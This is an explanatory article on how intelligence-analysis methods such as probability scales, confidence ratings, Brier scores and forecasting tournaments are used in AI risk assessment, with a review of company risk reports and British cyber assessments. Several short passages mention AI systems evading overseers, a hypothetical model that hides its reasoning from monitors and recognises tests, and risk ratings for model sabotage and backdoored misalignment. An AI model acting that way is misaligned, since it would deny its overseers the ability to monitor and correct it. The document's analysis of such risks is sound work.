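# Intelligence analysis methods in AI risk assessment

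## Intelligence analysis and its routes into AI work

Intelligence analysis is the work of judging what is true, or likely to become true, from incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, for someone who has to make a decision. An analyst in a government agency might have satellite photographs, an intercepted phone call and the testimony of a defector who has reasons to lie. The analyst has to use these to tell a minister or a president how likely it is that a foreign army is about to move, and how far to trust that estimate. The analyst does not choose the policy, and cannot wait for the archives to open, as a historian can, because the decision usually has to be made before then.

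People who assess risks from artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar shortage of evidence. The harms they study include deliberate misuse, accidents, damage to social life, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Some of these harms have no past cases to count. Companies keep much of what they know about their strongest models private, and states hide their military programmes. Over roughly the past decade, former analysts, officials and researchers with intelligence funding have offered this field their tradecraft, the methods and standards by which analysts reach and express judgements. The field has mainly borrowed probability words with fixed meanings, written procedures for testing explanations, profiles of possible attackers, and forecasting tournaments.

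### The Iraq estimate and the reforms after it

Several of these methods predate 2002, but US agencies wrote them into rules and began to test them at scale after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002, as war approached, the agencies set out their joint judgements on Iraq in a National Intelligence Estimate. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a later official inquiry, records that they told policymakers Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, could assemble a device by the end of the decade, and had biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme and no biological arsenal.

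The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments". It gave three causes: the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The commissioners found no sign that anyone had distorted the evidence; the analysts believed what they wrote. Because the errors were honest, the finding suggested a need for better methods. The commission advised the president to press analysts on how much they did not know, and to accept no important assessment until they had explained how they reached it and what else might be true.

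Congress had already created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. It did so through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, a response to both the September 11 attacks and Iraq. The act also required ODNI to make someone responsible for proper tradecraft in finished reports, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website. ODNI put the standards into a directive, ICD 203, in 2007, revised it in January 2015 and approved it again in June 2023.

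ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) contains a counterpart to each of the commission's complaints about Iraq. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the chance that an opponent is deceiving them. They must distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, state any assumption the argument depends on, and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must weigh plausible alternatives and name the signs that would change their minds. They must explain their uncertainty, using a fixed scale of probability words, and keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the basis for the judgement. The rest of the nine standards cover relevance, clear argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visuals. Agency heads must ensure that analysts receive training in the standards every year.

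ODNI also tells analysts to use reasoning techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias", without naming any. For this, agencies adopted and widely taught structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that agencies strongly promoted the techniques but made little effort to learn whether they measurably improved analysis.

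The directive also has no rule for scoring a judgement against what later happened. Reviewers grade finished reports against its nine standards, and accuracy is only one of them, so a report can satisfy most of the standards and still be wrong.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research funder, was set up within ODNI in 2006 and took on the job of measuring accuracy. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes two projects that began in 2010. One was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts by trading points on future events. The other was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a forecasting tournament among research teams. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won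 the tournament. The crowd forecasts from both projects were often more accurate than traditional analysis.

The agencies hardly used either. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, one of whom estimated that the market's output appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates in total. The market's funding expired in 2020, and no office had permanently taken it over. None of the interviewees knew of a finished report that drew on the tournament's prediction polls, though the agencies did circulate the winning team's training module. Asked about obstacles, 60 per cent cited bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent a lack of interest in probability estimates and 48 per cent ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Only 8 per cent cited difficulty of use or the opacity of the method. Many interviewees had ties to the forecasting projects, so they are not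 a representative sample of the agencies, but those ties seem unlikely to have made them understate the use of their own tools.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One standard for scoring forecasts is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy of them will happen. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, unless the forecaster claimed certainty and was wrong.

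The Brier score works on one forecast at a time. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study of the tournament, traces it to weather forecasting. Its simplest form is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasting tournaments often use a two-sided version, which adds the squared error on the event's not happening. For a yes-or-no question the two errors are equal, so this doubles the score, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. A person who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25 on the simple version and 0.5 on the two-sided one. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version is in use.

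The score rewards discrimination between cases as well as calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent to each of ten events, and eight happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and the average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A rival gives 100 per cent to five of the same events, all of which happen, and 60 per cent to each of the other five, three of which happen. The rival is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better average score of (5 × 0 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.12 by distinguishing the more certain events from the doubtful ones.

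The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so stating a probability that is too high or too low worsens the expected score.

The Brier score barely penalises errors about rare disasters, which limits its use for judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. If the true chance of a catastrophe by some date is 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent, the tenfold error adds only 0.000081 to the expected score. No realistic number of questions would reveal so small a difference. A forecast about 2100 also cannot be scored until 2100.

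### Risk and threat

Intelligence agencies also bring to AI work a focus on threats, which are dangers from actors who intend harm. Risk is broader and includes exposure to harm from any cause, intended or not. Theft of an AI model's files by a foreign intelligence service is an example of a threat. An engineer who accidentally leaves the same files on an open server may create as much exposure without intending any harm. A faulty medical model that misses tumours also poses a risk, although no adversary is involved.

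Intelligence agencies mostly study threats, because governments set them up to watch other people. They usually divide this work into what an adversary can do and what it wants to do. The WMD Commission included both when it wrote that no intelligence mission was more important than understanding "the worst weapons that our enemies possess" and how those enemies intend to use them. Intentions are harder to assess, and the commission reported that the agencies knew little about many adversaries' weapons programmes and even less about their intentions.

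Questions about capability and intent suit AI misuse reasonably well, but they do not obviously apply to accidents or slow social damage. Loss of control is hard to classify because people dispute whether an AI system that evades its overseers has intentions in the relevant sense. An analyst who treats the system as an adversary assumes that it does.

### From IARPA to Georgetown and RAND

A former official who joins an AI organisation may bring a method, contacts, or a good reputation in Washington. The claim that an official brought a method requires some sign that the organisation went on to use it.

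IARPA's forecasting work had turned towards technology before anyone left the agency. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a programme that built directly on ACE and asked for forecasts of scientific and technical milestones, with some questions generated from patents and research papers.

Jason Matheny directed IARPA and then, in 2019, became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank focused on AI and security. Matheny later led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND, a large American research organisation (21st Century China Center, *Jason Matheny*). RAND (2022) announced Matheny's appointment as president and chief executive from 5 July 2022. Matheny still held the post when RAND (2026) named new trustees in April, and is listed first in RAND's *Leadership*,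 which has lists dating from as late as July 2026.

CSET's *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) presented Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project that it described as a variation on a proposal of Tetlock's. Foretell addressed a known weakness of forecasting tournaments, that questions precise enough to score are usually too narrow to guide policy. The team wrote three scenarios for 2025, which differed in how tense US–China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension, and each predictor into countable measures, such as trade or visas. About 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students, were available to predict those measures. The team then compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend and divided the gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval to put all the measures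 on one scale.

For US–China trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gave a "trend departure" of 0.9. Averaging this with three other measures gave 0.6 for rising tension, and the overall results favoured the two scenarios in which tension grew. The US Census Bureau put goods trade that year at about $650 billion, close to the projection and far from the crowd's forecast. One wrong forecast is weak evidence against a method, and Page and colleagues called theirs a proof of concept and had not yet compared the crowd with subject experts. They also chose not to add the predictors up into a single score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors without adding insight.

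According to RAND, which keeps the platform's archive, Foretell moved to a University of Maryland research centre as INFER and then to RAND as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND took it over in February 2024 and launched it under the new name that September (RAND, 2024). RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), from March, still lists the initiative in the same division as RAND's centres on AI security and on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, but the initiative has since closed. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts, and 298 of 409 questions were scored, according to the archive.

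The method spread from IARPA's tournament to Georgetown and RAND, and Matheny led both institutions when they adopted it. It is less certain that Matheny was responsible for either adoption, since the published accounts credit Tetlock's ideas and the staff who ran the platforms.

### Tetlock's team and the British assessors

Tetlock's route from forecasting tournaments to AI risk can be traced directly. He is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which started at the end of 2022 with a core team that also included Michael Page of the Foretell project. The founders described the earlier tournaments as a proof of concept, run in conditions chosen to give clear evidence about forecasting itself. They set out to adapt the method to problems those conditions had excluded, which involved low probabilities, distant or unobservable outcomes, and subjects too complex for a single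 forecast. AI risk has all of these features. When the institute launched, the group had just finished a tournament on threats to humanity with more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters, and it planned to search for early indicators of danger from AI. The institute's *About FRI* page now lists expert panels on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk.

In Britain, officials who already wrote intelligence assessments took up AI as a topic. In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government published a paper on the security risks of generative AI that drew on intelligence assessments. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber attacks over the following two years, using the government's standard probability terms. British officials also had their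 own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) asked whether it was a model for success in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*.

### Hiring by AI companies

The companies have also hired from the security world, but these hires are weaker evidence that intelligence methods have reached AI work. Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI, was acting under-secretary of defense for policy. Tarun Chhabra, who has the same job at Anthropic, coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council staff. In government, both largely used intelligence and made policy. In a 2026 podcast, Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, they described their work as briefing governments about AI and helping them use it. Asked how far American models led Chinese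 ones, Chhabra said six to nine months and Baker said around six. An analyst writing under ICD 203 would have had to add how sound the basis for such a figure was. Nobody expects that in a podcast, but the work they described doesn't require it either. This evidence shows only that they changed employers, and the same is true of the advisers in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, who include a former acting defense secretary and a former senator.

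James Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 until the Trump administration closed it in 2025 (a smaller version returned that October), and joined Anthropic in May 2026 as strategist-in-residence. The office, which Andrew Marshall set up in 1973, studied how trends in technology, labour and military affairs would affect one another over decades. Washington Technology's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* reports that Baker will lead analysis of AI's effects on American institutions and on competition with China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* describes his book project, which rates nations on more than 100 criteria across nine dimensions to show which way each is heading. This kind of long-range diagnosis differs from probability scales and scored forecasts, and Anthropic has not yet published anything that applies the framework to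 AI risk.

The clearest sign of tradecraft entering a company is an undated Anthropic job advertisement for a *Geopolitical Intelligence Analyst*. The role calls for five to eight years' experience and proficiency with structured analytic techniques, and intelligence community credentials are an advantage. The analyst would assess nation-state threats to the company's staff, operations and intellectual property, write country risk profiles, and advise on travel and office locations. These are ordinary duties for a corporate security analyst, and they do not include assessing the dangers of Anthropic's models.

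## Probability words and confidence levels

The Brier score requires a numerical probability, but intelligence reports usually express probability in words, such as "likely". Estimative language links the two with a fixed set of probability words, each with its own numerical range.

### Kent's odds table

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the CIA's estimates office, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20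 per cent to 80 per cent.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board, tried to fix this with a table. They first assigned odds to 11 common phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50 and "probably not" meant 30, each give or take 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7, give or take 5.

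Kent's scale of probability words left out "possible." He wanted analysts to use the word only for something that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. The phrase "serious possibility" broke this rule because the adjective hinted at odds without stating them.

Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary after colleagues resisted. Some laughed at his table of probability words. Others, whom he called the "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent deplored the second point but admitted it was true, and later experiments supported it.

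### The American and British scales

ICD 203 now requires American analysts to choose any likelihood term from a table of seven bands. Britain's equivalent is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick, which officials have also used in published assessments of AI. The British ranges here come from the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

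| ICD 203 terms | Range | PHIA yardstick terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
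| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American bands meet at their edges, so an estimate of exactly 20 per cent fits two terms. The British bands leave a gap of about five points between neighbouring terms. The UK Government's guidance doesn't explain the gaps, but they are too regular to be accidental. One effect is that an analyst who thinks the chance is 22 per cent has to decide whether the case is closer to "highly unlikely" or to "unlikely".

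The two scales also use different terms for the same probability. A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. An even chance falls in one of the gaps in the British scale, so it has no term. "Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban. The UK Government defends its scale by saying that it drew on academic research and matched the terms and ranges as closely as it could to an average reader's understanding.

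### Likelihood and analytic confidence

A probability states how likely an event is, while analytic confidence describes how sound the basis for that estimate is. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50 per cent and would hold that estimate with high confidence.

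A judgement about AI risk can combine a high probability with low confidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that a company's newest model can hide its reasoning from the company's monitors. The only evidence is a handful of the company's own tests, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests. The analyst should write that the model is likely to have this ability, and explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the tests are few and possibly compromised. One good outside test might move the estimate to 30 per cent or to 90, so a reader who knows that confidence is low has a reason to commission one before deciding whether to release the model. If the same 65 per cent rested on years of varied testing, there would be less reason to delay the decision for another test.

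British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using an evaluation tool with three categories: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then add a statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Volatility is likely to lower confidence ratings in AI work, since a new model can invalidate a judgement within months.

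ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two. The agencies have confused them before. The 2002 estimate on Iraq did not explain its confidence language, according to NIU, the agencies' own university. The agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a guide to 14 probability terms but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim less probable, or equally probable but based on thinner evidence.

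### How readers interpret the words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", according to Friedman and colleagues. The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouraging.

Surveys suggest that such misunderstandings are common, although some words are less prone to them than others. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion article to Kent's essay, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The respondents generally agreed on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but disagreed widely about many of the other expressions.

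A published probability scale helps only if readers have the numbers in front of them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online. One group saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, a second could click to open the full table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a control group had no guide. The control group's interpretations matched the official range 32 per cent of the time on average. Brackets raised this to 66 per cent, but neither the clickable table nor the hover text made a substantial difference. Officials who read such reports every week may do better than these participants. Still, the result counts against the usual practice of printing a scale once and leaving readers to remember it. ICD 203 prescribes the terms but does not require analysts to print the ranges next to them.

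### What rounding costs

Verbal bands would lose information even if every reader knew the scale, because 57 per cent and 78 per cent both appear as "likely". Friedman and colleagues measured the loss on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's tournament. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal band, so a forecast of 52 per cent, which falls under "roughly even chance", became 50 per cent. They then recalculated the Brier scores for each question and averaged the percentage change.

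The researchers repeated the exercise with coarser schemes, including one with three bands for low, moderate and high confidence. Another had two bands, because a phrase such as "we judge" means only that the analyst thinks something is more likely true than false. They also analysed superforecasters, the top 2 per cent of performers each year, separately.

| Scheme | Average worsening of Brier score, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
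|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands ("we judge") | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The loss is consistent, as Friedman and colleagues stress, but for the ICD 203 bands it is small, at less than 1 per cent for forecasters as a whole. Using confidence levels and phrases like "we judge" in place of probabilities, as the 2017 assessment did, does far more damage.

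The percentage losses for superforecasters are huge partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 99 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 93 per cent, the midpoint of the top band in the seven-band equal scheme, raises the score to 0.0049, which is 49 times as high but still excellent. A few such questions can pull up the average loss. The median losses for superforecasters are much lower, at 1.7 per cent with the ICD 203 bands and 10.2 per cent with seven equal bands.

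The study has limits that matter for AI. All the forecasters answered in numbers, so the study did not compare them with people who answered in words. They were volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

The method also assumes that a reader translates each word into the midpoint of its band. Experiments on readers show that this is optimistic. Suppose the true chance is 30 per cent and the analyst correctly writes "unlikely". Reading this as 32.5 per cent, the middle of the American band, adds about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Reading it as 10 per cent adds 0.04, 64 times as much. For ordinary probabilities, then, misunderstanding of the word probably adds more error than the width of the band does.

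### The case for words

The main argument for using words is that numbers can suggest false precision. The UK Government uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more exact than it is. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except the analyst's greater conviction. Words are also quicker to use, because an analyst briefing a minister can say "likely" without having to defend 65 per cent against 70.

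Some practitioners think even the verbal scale is too fine. One, writing in The Cipher Brief, complains that it requires needlessly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points, and says that very few of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used it. The complaint overstates the scale's precision, since five of the seven American bands are 10 to 25 points wide. The writer adds that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely". Those are ICD 203 terms, so some analysts may have kept the vocabulary while ignoring the ranges. Readers would then have to guess what probabilities the words stand for, as they did in 1951.

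Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst has to place a judgement somewhere on the number line before choosing the right word, so writing the number down takes little extra work. Their forecasters could use any percentage, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. This is still finer than seven bands, and the extra detail made the forecasts more accurate. The evidence suggests that the difference between 6 in 10 and 7 in 10, Lowenthal's example, carries information, at least over a few months. An analyst can also express imprecision with numbers by writing "60 to 75 per cent".

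Analysts also have a self-interested reason to prefer words, since vague judgements are hard to score. Kent thought that writers used phrases like "serious possibility" because they seemed to convey a meaning without making the writer responsible for it. Philip Tetlock said in a class hosted by Edge (2015) that scoring explicit probabilities was still a radical idea in much of the intelligence community. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but it has no scoring rule, so an analyst who hedges loses little. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main report series as early as January 1976, but four decades later ICD 203 still asked only for words.

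Numerical probabilities may have drawbacks too. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to back risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to what critics of numbers had feared. But when respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker forecasters. These results support training analysts before asking them for percentages, but not hiding the percentages from readers.

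On balance, the evidence favours printing a number or a range beside the probability word. This keeps the familiar language, and it was the only format that clearly improved understanding in Wintle and colleagues' experiment.

### Very small probabilities

The scales work worst at low probabilities, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie. In one forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The second figure is about eight times the first, yet both are a "remote chance" on the British scale. The American scale in ICD 203 starts at 1 per cent, so it has no term for 0.38 per cent.

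A difference of 2.6 percentage points can change a decision when the probabilities are near zero, though it would hardly matter between 50 and 52.6 per cent. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million. A government that ranks dangers by expected harm would treat these as different problems, but it could not tell them apart from the label they share.

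The tournament data give some evidence on whether people can tell such small probabilities apart. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal bands, superforecasters lost the most accuracy in the top and bottom bands, where their Brier scores worsened by 86 per cent on average, against 2 per cent in the middle band. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, probably because many of those forecasts were too extreme. So the extra detail near zero seems worth keeping when the forecaster has a proven record. But the bottom band ran from 0 to 14 per cent, and the questions closed within months. Nobody has shown that any group can reliably distinguish 0.38 per cent from 3 per cent for an event decades away.

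More bands would solve part of the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1 per cent, which would separate these two estimates but would not separate 0.38 per cent from one in a million. That would require a scale with bands that shrink by powers of ten. Alternatively, writers could give odds, which for these two estimates are about 1 in 260 and 1 in 33.

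Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the odds of extinction might prefer Kent's unqualified "possible". The modern scales have no equivalent, so an analyst using them has to pick a probability. Using Kent's word would be more candid, and it might still prompt contingency planning. However, a government couldn't use it to decide whether to spend more on AI risk than on asteroids or pandemics.

### The wording of company risk reports

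AI companies have begun to publish risk ratings that resemble estimative language but lack its numerical probability ranges. Anthropic's are the most explicit. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" that its models would take misaligned actions (actions against their developers' intentions) that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

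In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended this to four dangers:

| Danger | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The table has no numerical range for any of the ratings, and the text beneath it describes all four risks as "low". It is unclear whether "very low" is a smaller risk than "very low but not negligible", or whether the extra words are just for emphasis. Anthropic does quantify severity for sabotage, giving priority to scenarios that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "high" and "critical" to describe what a model can do, not how probable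 harm is.

A "low risk" is also harder to translate into a number than a "remote chance", because risk usually combines probability with severity. In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. Under that definition, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible outcome and a 10 per cent chance of one a tenth as bad are the same risk. To work out the probability from the risk, a reader would also need to know the severity.

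The labels have also shifted over time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic had already written, in the system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, that its assessment of alignment risk "remains" low. Either the company was using "low" loosely, to include "very low", or the August change was smaller than it looked. Readers could have told which if Anthropic had published the range each label covers.

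The August rating also mixed likelihood with confidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the reasoning: Anthropic's claims about its models implied that the main misalignment risk was "very low", but the company settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz doubted several of the claims and agreed with the adjustment. There is a good case for it. Suppose a safety argument, if sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The overall probability is

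0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

which is six times what the argument alone suggests. Doubt about the argument therefore belongs in the probability. But an analyst following ICD 203 or the British guidance would also have reported it separately, so that readers could tell a rating that had risen because models had become more dangerous from one that had risen because the tests had become less informative.

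Anthropic did make that separation elsewhere in the same report. Axios quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drawn the distinction too. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. This finding concerns the evidence, and the risk could still be very low.

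Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden backdoor, as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low". If Anthropic had given figures, it could have added the parts together and shown how much each contributed.

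## British intelligence assessments of AI, checked against events

The British government has published assessments of AI that use the PHIA yardstick, which has numerical ranges. Companies' risk labels have no such ranges, so nobody can check afterwards whether a label was right. Many of the British judgements also have dates, several of which have passed.

### Four assessments and what they left out

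The first assessment was the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023 with a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit. Its analysts used intelligence assessments alongside research, expert opinion and open sources. They covered a wider range of risks than any later assessment: cyber attacks, fraud, deepfakes, terrorist recruitment, weapons instructions, biased systems and careless use of AI in critical infrastructure. They excluded military uses, and looked only as far as 2025 because the technology was changing so fast. Their only comment on loss of control was that unpredictable AI systems could create unanticipated risks, although the main discussion paper addressed it directly.

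The other three assessments come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose assessment staff belong to the government profession that sets the yardstick. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, assessed how AI would help attackers over the next two years. It left out attacks on AI systems and the security risks of building AI into other software. The NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

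The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, did cover attacks on AI systems, but was otherwise confined to cyber intrusion and excluded wider threats such as influence operations. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. The fourth, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. It again covers intrusion by hostile actors, which leaves out accidents and most social harm. The NCSC's annual review, published the same month, contains further judgements for 2028.

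None of the first three assessments includes a confidence rating, although British guidance calls for one. Readers therefore cannot tell which judgements rest on good secret intelligence and which on informed guesswork.

### Ten judgements and their outcomes

The ten judgements below are among the clearest because each describes something an outsider could hope to observe. The last is from the annual review, as quoted in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026).

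| Source | Event | Term and range | Date passed? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Yes | Did not happen |
| UK government, October 2023 | Open-source models become more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Yes | Did not happen |
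| UK government, October 2023 | The pace of AI development slows in the period to 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Yes | Did not happen, on most measures |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Attackers achieve "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Yes | No public case |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Criminals' use of AI to gain access adds to the ransomware threat within two years | Likely, 55–75% | Yes | Probably happened |
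| NCSC, January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | Almost certain, 95–100% | Yes | Plausible, but hard to isolate |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are developed in the period to 2027 | Unlikely, 25–35% | No | No confirmed attack |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Skilled attackers use AI automation to evade detection and work at scale by 2027 | Highly likely, 80–90% | No | Already happened |
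| NCSC, May 2025 | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance, 0–5% | No | Has not happened |
| Constantin, November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on British critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | No | None reported |

The judgement about open models held up, though the gap with closed models was sometimes small. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. By then OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3. Later that year a few open models came first on individual tests, but none led overall.

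The analysts did not define the "pace of technological development". By one possible measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, it did not slow. METR found in March 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and possibly faster since 2024.

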